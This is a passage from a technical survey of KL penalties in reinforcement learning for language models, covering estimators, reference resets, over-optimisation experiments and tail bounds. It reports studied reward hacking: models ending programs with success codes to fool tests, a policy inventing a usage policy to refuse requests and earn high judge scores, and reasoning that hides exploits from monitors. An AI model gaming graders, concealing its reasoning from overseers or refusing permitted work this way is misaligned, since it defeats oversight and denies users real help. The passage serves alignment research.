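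Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places by training a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several values of β. The third column of this table gives the average push from each version in the two-token example, which is the derivative with respect to token A's score before conversion to a probability. The correct value is 0.275.

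| Estimator | Place | Average push towards the reference policy | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | 0.275 | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | 0.025 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | 0.250 | Stable |

Putting k3 in the reward can even push the policy further from the reference policy. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 under the reference policy but only 0.01 under the current one. A correct penalty would push that probability back up. But k3 is 50 − 1 − 3.9 ≈ 45, so subtracting it from the reward heavily penalizes the token and makes it even rarer. This probably contributed to the collapses.

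Putting k1 in the reward gave more accurate models than the other stable version. At β = 0.05, its average advantage with Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions from outside the training data. With Llama-3.1-8B it was 16% and 4%. These experiments used a known correct answer for each problem, so they measured accuracy and stability but not resistance to exploits. A weaker penalty generally gave higher accuracy, and the run with no penalty did best in a separate test on code reasoning.

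Liu and colleagues proved that k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, provided that the samples come from the current policy. k2 is half the square of k1, so differentiating it gives k1, or −ln δ, as the weight on each response. Differentiating k3 gives 1 − δ instead. The two weights are almost equal when δ is close to 1, but they differ greatly for an exploit that has gone from rare to common. If a response has become 500 times as likely (δ = 1/500), the correct weight is ln 500 = 6.2, while k3's weight is 0.998 and can't exceed 1 however common the response becomes.

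This weakness undermines the protection that comes from an exploit being rare. Shah and colleagues show that k3 in the loss works like a per-token penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Raising an exploit's frequency to 50% gives a divergence of 0.69 nats in this direction, whether the reference policy used the exploit once in a thousand attempts or once in a million. In the usual direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the divergence is 2.8 nats in the first case and 6.2 in the second.

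The effect on the earlier coding example, with its honest solution, failed attempt and exploit, is large. If we treat each response as one token, the best policy under the swapped penalty is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.2, this policy exploits in 81% of attempts, compared with 5.6% under the usual penalty. A larger β reduces the exploit rate but also holds back honest solutions, so the true reward peaks at about 0.4 instead of 0.92. Real responses have many tokens and real training may not reach the optimum, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a value of β means little unless the developer also reports the estimator and where it goes.

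PPO can take several gradient steps on one batch, and large training runs often generate new responses while still learning from earlier ones, so the samples may come from a slightly older policy. A penalty in the loss then needs a correction for the difference between the two policies. Liu and colleagues found that implementations commonly omit it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out which weights each estimator needs for this correction in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

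The penalty may also help stabilize training. When Shah and colleagues trained on samples that were many updates old, some runs became unstable without a penalty. Using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept training stable with a β of only 0.005.

### Resetting the reference policy

During a long run, the KL penalty can grow until it cancels most of the reward for further improvement. ProRL, a training recipe from 2025, periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. This resets the measured divergence to zero, so the policy can change further.

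At the optimum, these resets are equivalent to using a weaker penalty. The best policy in the first round is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). If that becomes the new reference policy, the second round multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds, the best policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(k r(y)/β)

which is also the best policy for a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the coding example, a β of 0.2 gives an exploit rate of 5.6% after one round, 42.6% after two and 99.1% after four. Every reset makes the exploits learned so far free to repeat, so regular resets turn a limit on total drift into a limit on drift per round.

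Real training doesn't always follow this formula. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward. It supplied the preferences for training the proxy reward model and then judged the results. These are the shares of summaries that it preferred to a reference summary:

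| Model | Fixed reference policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, no fixed β that they tried matched the resets. They also compared a run with a β of 0.3 and resets every 200 steps to a run with a fixed β of 0.06, which the formula predicts should match after about 1,200 steps. By then the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Lowering β on a schedule (β/2, β/3 and so on) helped but still did worse than resetting.

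Ackermann and colleagues explain this by where training settles in parameter space. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flat region, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. They argue that a sharp peak in the proxy reward is more likely than a flat region to come from an error in the reward model, and they found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as the gradient shrank. The next round starts from this flat region, and the penalty keeps the policy near it. For the same reason, they also penalise large gradients directly.

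The difference may have another cause. They put the KL penalty in the loss, using their training software's standard estimate. If that estimate was k3, as is usual for GRPO, resets and a lower β would have different optima anyway, because the β/k formula assumes a correct KL penalty.

The advantage also didn't carry over to general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge. The win rates for three model sizes were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty.

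### Combining the two limits

He and colleagues argue that the per-update limit and the penalty on total drift increasingly conflict. A policy has to stay close to both its previous version and the reference policy, and as those two move apart, fewer policies are close to both. Their proposal replaces the two separate limits with one objective:

E[A(y)] − β [ α KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_old) ]

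One method combines two KL penalties, one towards the reference policy π_ref with weight α and one towards the policy before the current update, π_old, with weight 1−α, where α lies between 0 and 1. This is provably the same as a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two policies, proportional to π_ref^α × π_old^(1−α). Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary penalty, and setting α = 0 amounts to resetting the reference policy at every update.

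For values in between, we can work out where repeated updates lead if the proxy reward stays fixed and each update reaches its optimum. Each update adds r/β to the logarithm of a response's weight and keeps a fraction 1 − α of what earlier updates added. The total approaches

(r/β) × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = r/(αβ)

so the policy ends where an ordinary penalty of αβ would have taken it. With β = 0.2 and α = 0.5, that is a penalty of 0.1, which gives an exploit rate of 42.6% in the coding example. Total drift stays limited, unlike with endless resets, but the limit is looser than β alone suggests.

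In a test on helpfulness, a judge model preferred the responses of ordinary PPO to those of the starting model 80.9% of the time. Adding the combined penalty to PPO raised this to 90.4%. The new method also achieved more proxy reward for the same KL divergence from the reference policy. A weaker penalty alone can't explain that, since the ordinary optimum already has the highest possible proxy reward for its divergence. The new method probably just got closer to the optimum. He and colleagues didn't measure exploits separately. Whether it's good to reach policies that the two limits would have excluded depends on whether those policies score well without exploiting the proxy reward.

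### Who uses a KL penalty now

Developers drop the KL penalty more often with checkable answers than with reward models. Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies his book, that this is mainly because checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation.

| Recipe | KL penalty towards a reference policy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, with k3 in the loss | Shah and colleagues |
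| ProRL | Yes, with k2 in the loss and resets | Liu and colleagues |
| DAPO | No, to allow more exploration and save memory | Shah and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 | No | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | No | Lambert |
| TMax | No, after tests with a small penalty | Lambert |

The sources disagree about whether Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, kept the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that did, while Lambert reports that it had neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

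In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final version omits the penalty. Training became less stable when tasks took more than 10 turns, but not when they took fewer than 5.

Developers of such agents now worry more about the gap between the policy that generates the samples and the one that learns from them. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes a typical solution. For reasoning tasks, the model was trained without a KL penalty, "to accelerate RL improvement", but with PPO-style clipping, with a range of 0.8 to 1.28. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can give the same token different probabilities, so training ignores any token for which one probability is more than twice the other. DPPO,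 another method from 2026, instead ignores tokens when the estimated divergence between the two distributions is too large.

These methods make training more stable, but they compare the policy with a recent version of itself, so they don't limit its total drift. Leaving total drift unlimited is reasonable if the grader is sound, but a task with checkable answers can still have an unsound grader. In audits of coding benchmarks, AI attackers fooled the graders of about a fifth of the tasks. For those tasks, dropping the KL penalty removes a defence that the developer may still need.

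All the recipes in the table come from developers who publish their models' weights. They are weak evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their latest models, since those companies may use a different penalty or none.

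## What experiments show about KL penalties

The formulas for a KL penalty describe the best policy that training could reach, so only experiments can show whether a penalty increases the true reward in practice. Because the true reward is usually unavailable, researchers often use a stronger "gold" grader in its place, as Ackermann and colleagues did.

### A large reward model in place of people

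The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold grader to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

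The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold reward for each method, using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

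The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. The gain falls to 0.75 at 9 nats and to zero at 16 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more gently. It returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

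The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). The other formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so over-optimisation did less harm. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

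Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so a safe KL budget for one method does not indicate a safe budget for the other. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without changing either score.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

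Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied the penalty and found that it did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle closer to the starting policy, as stopping it earlier would have done.

The penalised runs got more proxy reward than unpenalised runs at the same KL divergence, as theory predicts, but no more gold reward.

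If this result holds generally, a KL penalty protects a policy only by stopping it at some point on a curve that the developer can't see. The policy will go past the peak if the penalty is too weak and stop before reaching it if the penalty is too strong. A developer could then do just as well by saving checkpoints during training and using one from before the divergence grew too large.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the training algorithm's settings), and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits each update, which slows the drift from the starting policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why. Real raters also don't always choose the response that serves them best, and the gold model leaves out this source of error.

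### Small penalties against an AI judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar test with newer models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller models as judges to imitate its scores. The largest judge that scored responses without reasoning first had 14 billion parameters and agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary responses (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

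They then used this judge to train Llama-3.1-8B with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge, was similar at every weight. In their other runs, larger judges had delayed reward hacking, but none had prevented it.

The weights may simply have been too small. GRPO, the algorithm in these runs, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a prompt. Suppose half of a group are exploits, which all get one score, and the rest all get a lower score. After the division, the exploits have a reward of +1 and the others −1, however small the original difference was. For the exploit rate to settle at 50%, the penalty has to cancel this gap of 2:

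β ln[(1 − q)/q] = 2

where q is the reference policy's exploit rate.

| Exploit rate of the reference policy | β needed to hold the rate at 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 |

Stopping even the rarest of these exploits would take a larger penalty weight than any in the sweep. This is a rough estimate, because scores within a group also vary for other reasons, which narrows the gap. But if the runs used k3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, the penalty was weaker than the calculation assumes. The sweep is good evidence against relying on weights of 0.1 or less with this kind of judge, but it doesn't show how well a much stronger penalty would work.

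Liu and colleagues also found that gold graders can be exploited. When they trained policies with judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising, but the best-scoring Llama policy had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. It did this in all of the roughly 100 responses they read. The gold judge still gave this strategy high scores after they rewrote its instructions to guard against it.

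The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. These runs had no KL penalty. Any experiment that relies on a gold grader can therefore miss exploits that work on both the proxy and the gold grader, so someone needs to read the responses.

### What a stronger penalty costs

Li and colleagues tried larger KL penalty weights (β) on their small multiplication network. In the version where each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty removed most of the wrong answers and reached 97.8% accuracy. Raising β to 0.3 brought wrong answers back to their original share of accepted answers, about 13%, and accuracy dropped to 82.1%. Both figures are averages over ten runs.

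Most of that loss arises because, under pass/fail grading, a KL-penalised optimum preserves the mix of right and wrong answers among those the grader accepts. With 13% of accepted answers wrong, even a policy that passed every time could be right only 87% of the time. The other five points come from answers that the grader rejected.

They conclude that a penalty helps only if the reference policy's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. That condition probably held in the version where all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, which became far more common at a higher learning rate. They didn't test a penalty at that learning rate.

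Repairing the grader avoided the trade-off. In another test, the grader accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one that was the same for every problem and one that varied. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, and removing the varying ones led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. A developer who can repair only some of a grader's flaws should probably start with those that the model can exploit in the same way on many tasks.

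### How much KL divergence the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large a KL budget should be for a reward model trained on M comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K nats can't improve the average true reward by more than

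σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms come from separate limits:

- **Divergence.** For any positive number t, a policy that moves K nats can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).
- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data reveal nothing about the others, so the policy can at best choose the best of those 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

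Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), increasing it further can't raise this ceiling on the gain, though the policy can still get worse by exploiting errors in the reward model. If p is 1%, that threshold is 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million. Using the million comparisons raises the ceiling by only 14%.

The result gives a growth rate rather than a number a developer could use directly. The fraction p is idealised, and the proof that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit uses ln(p√(2M)) for the data term. With 100,000 comparisons, that term is 1.5 nats instead of 7.6, so the range is wide.

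Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold reward that best-of-n reaches grows with the number of comparisons, M. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and three proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varied M from 600 to 300,000, and allowed up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(ln M) over ln M.

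They also calculated the optimum under a KL penalty by reweighting the sampled responses, and found the same pattern. The results followed it less closely when random noise changed a third of the labels. They didn't train any policies, so the results don't reflect problems that can arise during training. They added data by adding prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of the prompts.

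Collecting comparisons during training may allow a larger budget. Gao and colleagues consider splitting a run into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances from each round add up to d, their formula predicts an extra gain in gold reward of b × d × ln k. They derived this from the fitted curve and didn't test it.

### Where a penalty has helped

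A KL penalty did help in several experiments described earlier. It kept text coherent in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments and made training more stable in those of Shah and colleagues and in TMax.

In these cases, even a small KL weight can protect coherence or stability, because the model doesn't gain a large reward by losing them. To prevent an exploit, the penalty has to outweigh the reward the exploit earns.

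Ackermann and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that KL penalties help when the reward is flawed. Their run with regular resets of the reference policy had a much higher gold reward than a fixed-reference run with a similar proxy reward. A penalty that only affected when training stopped couldn't easily produce that difference. But the benefit seems to have come from moving the reference policy, since no fixed penalty weight they tried matched it. The advantage also disappeared on general instructions.

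### Exploits that vanish from the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of cheating. A KL penalty too weak to stop an exploit can still change the reasoning a model writes before using the exploit.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open-weight models on hard programming problems. The models could exploit the test suite in three ways, one of which was to end the program with a success code before the tests ran. The instructions described all three and asked the model not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and putting the reasoning in the right format earned 1.

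In experiments with KL weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, all four models learned to exploit the tests at most of these weights. The KL penalty for exploiting the tests was very small compared with the reward for passing them. At a weight of 0.02, going from one exploit in a million attempts to one in every attempt adds a penalty of 0.02 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.28, while passing is worth at least 2 after the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation.

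While reading the transcripts, the researchers noticed that a model trained with the penalty wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly and then used an exploit. Their employer, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published follow-up experiments in June 2026 using problems that the model could solve less than 2% of the time.

The team trained Olmo-3-32b with three random seeds, both without a KL penalty and with one weighted at 0.02. The model learned the exploits either way, but its reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. Reasoning is unfaithful here if it doesn't match what the model then does. They trained Qwen-2.5-32b with only one seed. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly 100% was with it.

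This probably happens because the tests grade only the code, while the penalty also covers the reasoning. If describing an exploit in the reasoning adds 10 nats to the KL divergence, then at a weight of 0.02 the penalty is 0.2, which is small compared with the reward for passing. But if the model can use the exploit without describing it, training still removes the description, because it adds to the penalty without increasing the reward. Training would keep the description if the model needed it to work out the exploit.

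Other evidence supports this explanation. The reasoning stayed much closer to the reference policy in the runs where it was unfaithful. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the code, unfaithful reasoning became about half as common. The remaining half must have another cause, which may be memorisation, since the same three exploits worked on every problem. But memorisation alone can't explain the results, because Olmo usually described the exploits when there was no penalty.

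Real exploits may be harder to use without written reasoning, but many are probably simple enough that models don't need it. In several test environments with known exploits, including *EvilGenie*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always come up with the exploit without reasoning first.

Subtracting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, when a successful exploit earned 4 points, made the reasoning almost completely faithful. But an AI judge decided what was faithful, so the penalty adds another proxy that the model could learn to exploit. The penalty also makes the original exploit easier to see without making it less common.

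On separate tests of misaligned behaviour, such as whether a model would frame a colleague, models with faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often as models that hid their exploits. This held both without a penalty and with a penalty plus the deduction for unfaithful reasoning. The team suggests that a model that reasons openly about cheating learns a more general lesson, while one that doesn't may just have memorised a trick.

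The evidence for that is limited. In the earlier experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had about the same overall misalignment score without a KL penalty (4.0%) as with a penalty weight of 0.02 (4.3%). Misalignment also varied a lot between tests.

The loss of faithful reasoning is the more serious concern for a developer who relies on a monitor. Most of the reward hacking Thaman observed came with a written rationale, and a KL penalty on the reasoning could remove much of that evidence while the exploits continue. UK AISI argues that companies should therefore disclose whether they use such a penalty if they claim not to train their models' reasoning. It doesn't know whether the leading companies use one.

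### Fewer kinds of answer

Korbak and colleagues recommended a KL penalty partly because it prevents a policy from always giving the same response. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty often fails to preserve variety. When the penalty is weak, or when all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy tends to concentrate on one kind of high-scoring answer. A better training algorithm can't fix this, because it would only get closer to that policy.

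Suppose the reference policy gives two good answers equally often, and the grader scores them 1.0 and 1.1. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, the better-scoring answer becomes e^(0.1/0.2) = 1.6 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.02, it becomes 148 times as likely, so the trained policy gives it more than 99% of the time. If two answers score the same, one that was 100 times rarer than the other under the reference policy stays 100 times rarer.

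By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse. The two results are compatible because the proof only guarantees that every response the reference policy can give keeps a probability above zero. That probability could be as low as one in a billion, so the response would almost never be sampled.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward. A KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which makes the policy produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues instead rescale the rewards so that all high-scoring kinds of answer get a substantial share of the probability.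 This improved both variety and performance in their experiments with language models and molecule-designing models.

Both remedies could be dangerous with a flawed grader, because exploits are also high-scoring answers. In the earlier pass/fail example, giving honest solutions and exploits equal shares would raise the exploit rate from about 0.5% to 50%. With the speed bonus, the exploit scored 1.5 and the honest solution 1. A policy that chose each in proportion to its reward would exploit in 60% of attempts, compared with 5.6% under an ordinary penalty of 0.2.

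## Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee a good outcome

A KL limit provides a guarantee if extreme proxy rewards are rare enough under the reference policy. Otherwise, a policy can stay extremely close to the reference policy and still earn an enormous proxy reward without achieving anything useful.

### The favourable case

A score is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, roughly speaking, its extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (Exactly, ln E[e^(λ(r − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every number λ, where m is the average score.) Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the σ√(2K) limit from Aouad and colleagues' model, which assumed normally distributed rewards, holds for all such scores. If a score is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, then for any other policy π,

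change in average score ≤ √(2σ² × KL(π ‖ π_ref))

With σ = 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats can change the average score by at most 1, and a policy at 8 nats can change it by at most 4. These limits apply to any training algorithm and to best-of-n.

The limit applies to falls as well as rises, and to the true reward as well as the proxy. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian, a policy at 0.02 nats can't lower it by more than 0.2 standard deviations. At 8 nats, the limit allows a fall of 4 standard deviations, so it gives little assurance.

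Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the ceiling with an exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Its gain in proxy reward is

β × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)]

In the earlier coding example with β = 0.2, the two divergences are 1.54 and 2.47 nats, so the gain is 0.80, which matches the rise in proxy reward from 0.20 to 1.00. If rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the policy reaches Mroueh's ceiling.

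They also show that the change in true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's true reward and the factor e^(r/β)/Z by which training multiplies its probability. The true reward therefore rises only if the responses that training favours tend to be better. An error in r is in the exponent, so its effect can grow exponentially as β falls.

A developer can estimate this change before training if a trusted grader can score a sample of the reference policy's responses. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough in tests, but that many samples will usually miss an exploit that the reference policy uses once in a million attempts.

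### How optimisation divides between value and error

Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the grader's error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_V² and σ_X². Among responses that score s above average, the true reward is on average above its own mean by

s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Under a KL penalty, the gain in proxy reward is split between the true reward V and the error X in proportion to their variances. The best policy raises the average of V by σ_V²/β and the average of X by σ_X²/β, and its KL divergence is (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β²). If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true reward, only a fifth of the gain in proxy reward is true reward. For example, with σ_V = 1, σ_X = 2 and β = 1, the proxy reward rises by 5 and the true reward by 1, at a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. Halving β doubles both gains and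 raises the KL divergence to 10 nats. Most of the gain is still error, but the true reward never falls, however small β is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this result without assuming normal distributions. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Light-tailed means, roughly, that the chance of exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows.

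The factor e^((V + X)/β) splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). When the error X is independent of the true reward V, the second factor doesn't make any particular value of V more likely. The best policy then has the same true reward as if it had been trained on V alone, and the error only increases the KL divergence.

### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t³ does. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that limit.

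Their construction takes the reference policy and changes only how often the score exceeds a threshold t, raising that probability to c/t. Everything else keeps its relative frequency. Two things then happen as t grows:

- **Reward.** A fraction c/t of responses score more than t, so they add more than (c/t) × t = c to the average, whatever t is.
- **KL divergence.** This is approximately (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the reference policy's chance of exceeding t. If the tail is heavy, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks to zero.

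The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 under three kinds of tail. In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 for the power law and about 10 for the other two.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Power law (1/t³) | Exponential (e^−t) | Normal (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
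| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

If c grows slowly with t, the reward also grows without limit. No penalty weight β can prevent this. With a heavy tail, the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The false KernelBench speedup of almost 94,000 times shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward is the raw speedup, and the reference policy uses the exploit behind that result once in a million attempts. A policy that uses it once in a thousand attempts raises the average reward by about 94, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.006 nats. Making every program twice as fast without the exploit would raise the average reward by about 1.

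Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for training that raises the proxy reward without improving the model. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost zero KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same true reward, but its proxy reward can be arbitrarily high.

They don't claim that training would find these policies. With a fixed β, they think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might let the true reward grow too. They are more worried about a cap on KL divergence, or a β that adjusts to hold it at a target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the grader, and how extreme the exploits are. Under a cap, improving quality uses up KL divergence that could go to exploits. Once exploits supply most of the reward,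 giving up quality reduces the reward only slightly, so they expect quality to end up near the reference policy's level. The argument is informal, and they didn't test it by training a policy.

Whether the error has light or heavy tails also matters when a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the true reward is normally distributed and the error follows a power law, a score above 100 almost always comes from an ordinary response with an error of about 100. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses falls back to the average for all responses.

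### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real graders' scores have heavy tails, using two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. Two of the three sets of scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

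Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for token sequences that the 7B reward model overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 in average reward.

These results are encouraging, but both reward models are old, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but don't prove it.

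Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a small policy to attack a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail. The policy's reward kept rising while a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. The set-up is artificial, and the tail appeared under the trained policy, while the theorem concerns the reference policy. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary samples can be a poor guide to the scores an optimiser will reach.

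Kwa and colleagues propose using a bounded or light-tailed reward. If every score lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, and a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise its average score by at most 0.1. This works less well when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, receives the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fall below the clipping limit.

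### Why best-of-n avoids the severe form

Best-of-n has a built-in safeguard, because drawing n responses can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. In the third row of the table, the constructed policy makes scores above 10,000 a billion times as likely, which best-of-n would need a billion draws to match.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound for sub-Weibull rewards, whose chance of exceeding t is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. At θ = 2 the tail is like a normal distribution's, at θ = 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it is heavy. They replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence:

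D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E_π[ (π/π_ref)^(α − 1) ]

For α above 1, the Rényi divergence gives more weight than KL to responses that have become many times as likely. Limiting it provably limits the proxy reward when the reward's tail is sub-Weibull, whereas limiting KL doesn't do so for θ below 1. For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence is at most ln n, so the proxy reward grows no faster than a constant times (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, the bound is proportional to (ln n)², which is about 21 for 100 draws and about 85 for 10,000.

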